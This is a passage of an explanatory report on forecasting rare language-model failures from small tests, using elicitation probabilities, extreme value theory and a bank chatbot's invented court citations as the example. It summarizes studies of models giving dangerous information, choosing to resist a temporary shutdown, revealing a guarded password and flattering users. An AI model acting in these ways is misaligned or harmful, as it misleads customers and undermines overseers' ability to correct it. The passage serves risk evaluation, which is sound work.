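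To test the model's predictions, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of language models that scored lowest on the missing task to estimate how it related to those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that does not account for errors specific to a task and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone.

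Using several abilities therefore clearly beats using size, but the improvement over the earlier method is not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task about the order of events. The evidence on what the scores measure is also mixed. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant ability, closely related to size, that explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. The two largest abilities in Kearns's model explain 41% and 36%. But a version with the same transformation and no term for size gave almost the same split, so the transformation, rather than the size term, seems to have removed the dominant ability.

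The bank could not use this method for its own test because it would need many other models' results on that test. Kearns's findings could help it interpret a leaderboard, where 19 scores may reflect only about three distinct abilities.

### The chance that a query causes a failure

Neither method is designed for failures so rare that a test of 1,000 answers contains none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of such a test by measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. They call this the elicitation probability:

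$$p(x) = P(\text{an answer to query } x \text{ shows the behaviour})$$

If the bank asks the same question 10,000 times and one answer cites a court ruling that doesn't exist, the question's elicitation probability is about 0.0001. Other questions will have higher or lower probabilities. As customers ask more questions, the highest probability among them tends to rise, because a larger sample is more likely to include a question with an unusually high one.

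To forecast that rise, Jones and colleagues turn each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. It shows that for many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of queries that score above *ψ* falls exponentially once *ψ* is large. The logarithm of that share, *S*(*ψ*), is then a straight line:

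$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that one query in *n* exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among *n* queries. At that score *S* equals 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of *n*. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues expected the Gumbel pattern by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more training, and then checked it against data.

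### A forecast from two points

Suppose the worst query in 100 produces an invented citation with probability 0.0001 (10<sup>−4</sup>), and the worst in 1,000 with probability 0.001 (10<sup>−3</sup>). Ten times as many queries reduced the size of the exponent from 4 to 3. A straight line in *ψ* means that every further tenfold increase in queries also reduces the exponent to three quarters of its previous size.

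| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |

The tail equation gives the same result with *a* = −8.0 and *b* = −22.4, using natural logarithms.

The forecast of 0.02 applies to the single worst query, so it doesn't mean that 2% of customers will receive an invented citation. The chance that at least one of them will is

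$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the elicitation probability of query *i*. If the line holds for the riskiest 1% of 100,000 queries, those 1,000 queries would produce about half an invented citation on average, which means roughly a 40% chance of at least one. Most of that risk comes from queries that are individually much safer than the worst one.

Two points are too few for a real forecast. If the second probability were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.06, and if it were 0.0005, the forecast would be 0.006. A fourfold difference in one measurement changes the forecast tenfold. Fitting ten points helps, but they still come from the extreme end of one random sample.

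### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse, where a failure is an answer that gives dangerous information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of such an answer among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. Across all the test sizes they tried, from 100 queries upwards, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

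The average error over all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so even if every forecast in the better 72% was off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of mistake, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

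The method did better on a less extreme problem. Jones and colleagues gave a model many sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would shut it down temporarily. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve.

In all these experiments, the simulated deployment was at most 1,000 times as large as the test. A popular chatbot receives billions of queries, and nobody has checked whether the line holds at that scale.

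Measuring the probabilities can also require many samples. To see about ten failures from a query that fails with probability 0.001, an evaluator needs 10,000 answers, so 1,000 such queries need ten million. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one exact sentence as the failure and calculating the model's probability of writing it, which requires no sampling. An invented citation can take any form, so the bank would have to sample answers.

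In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, including for made-up facts and flattery. Their method needs access to the model's internal workings, so a bank that rents its model from another company couldn't use it. They also found that a harmless rewording of a query can change the probability of a failure by several powers of ten, so the bank's test should include many of the ways customers ask the same thing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by multiplying a series of larger probabilities, much as six successive one-in-ten chances make one in a million.

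### When test queries differ from real ones

The forecast assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool of machine-written queries, so their 86% is a result for ideal conditions. They did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) deliberately made the test queries differ from the deployment queries. They told a model to keep a password secret and forecast how likely the worst query was to make it reveal the password. The forecasts' average squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when the test contained only the mildest kind of query and the deployment contained the others, so the typical error about doubled.

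Even a random sample of real queries may not be enough to forecast rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum also took WildChat messages that a filter had marked as toxic and split them at random into test and deployment sets. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

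A random split can fail in this way because the line bends beyond the range of the test, or because the test happens to miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one customer in 5,000 asks the bank's chatbot for a court ruling to support a complaint, and the chatbot invents one 30% of the time. A random test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing no such request. The bank would then fit its line to ordinary questions and might forecast that the highest probability among the next 100,000 queries will be 0.02. About 20 of those queries would ask for a ruling, and the chatbot would invent one in about six cases.

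No line fitted to the ordinary questions would reveal this. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by about 3 on the WildChat messages. But the retraining uses large sets of queries that include the rare kind, so someone has to know about that kind or collect enough data to include it.

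If the bank's staff already suspect that requests for court rulings are a problem, they can test them directly instead of forecasting. As with the fraud cases, they can write items for such requests and weight the failure rate by the share of real conversations that contain them.
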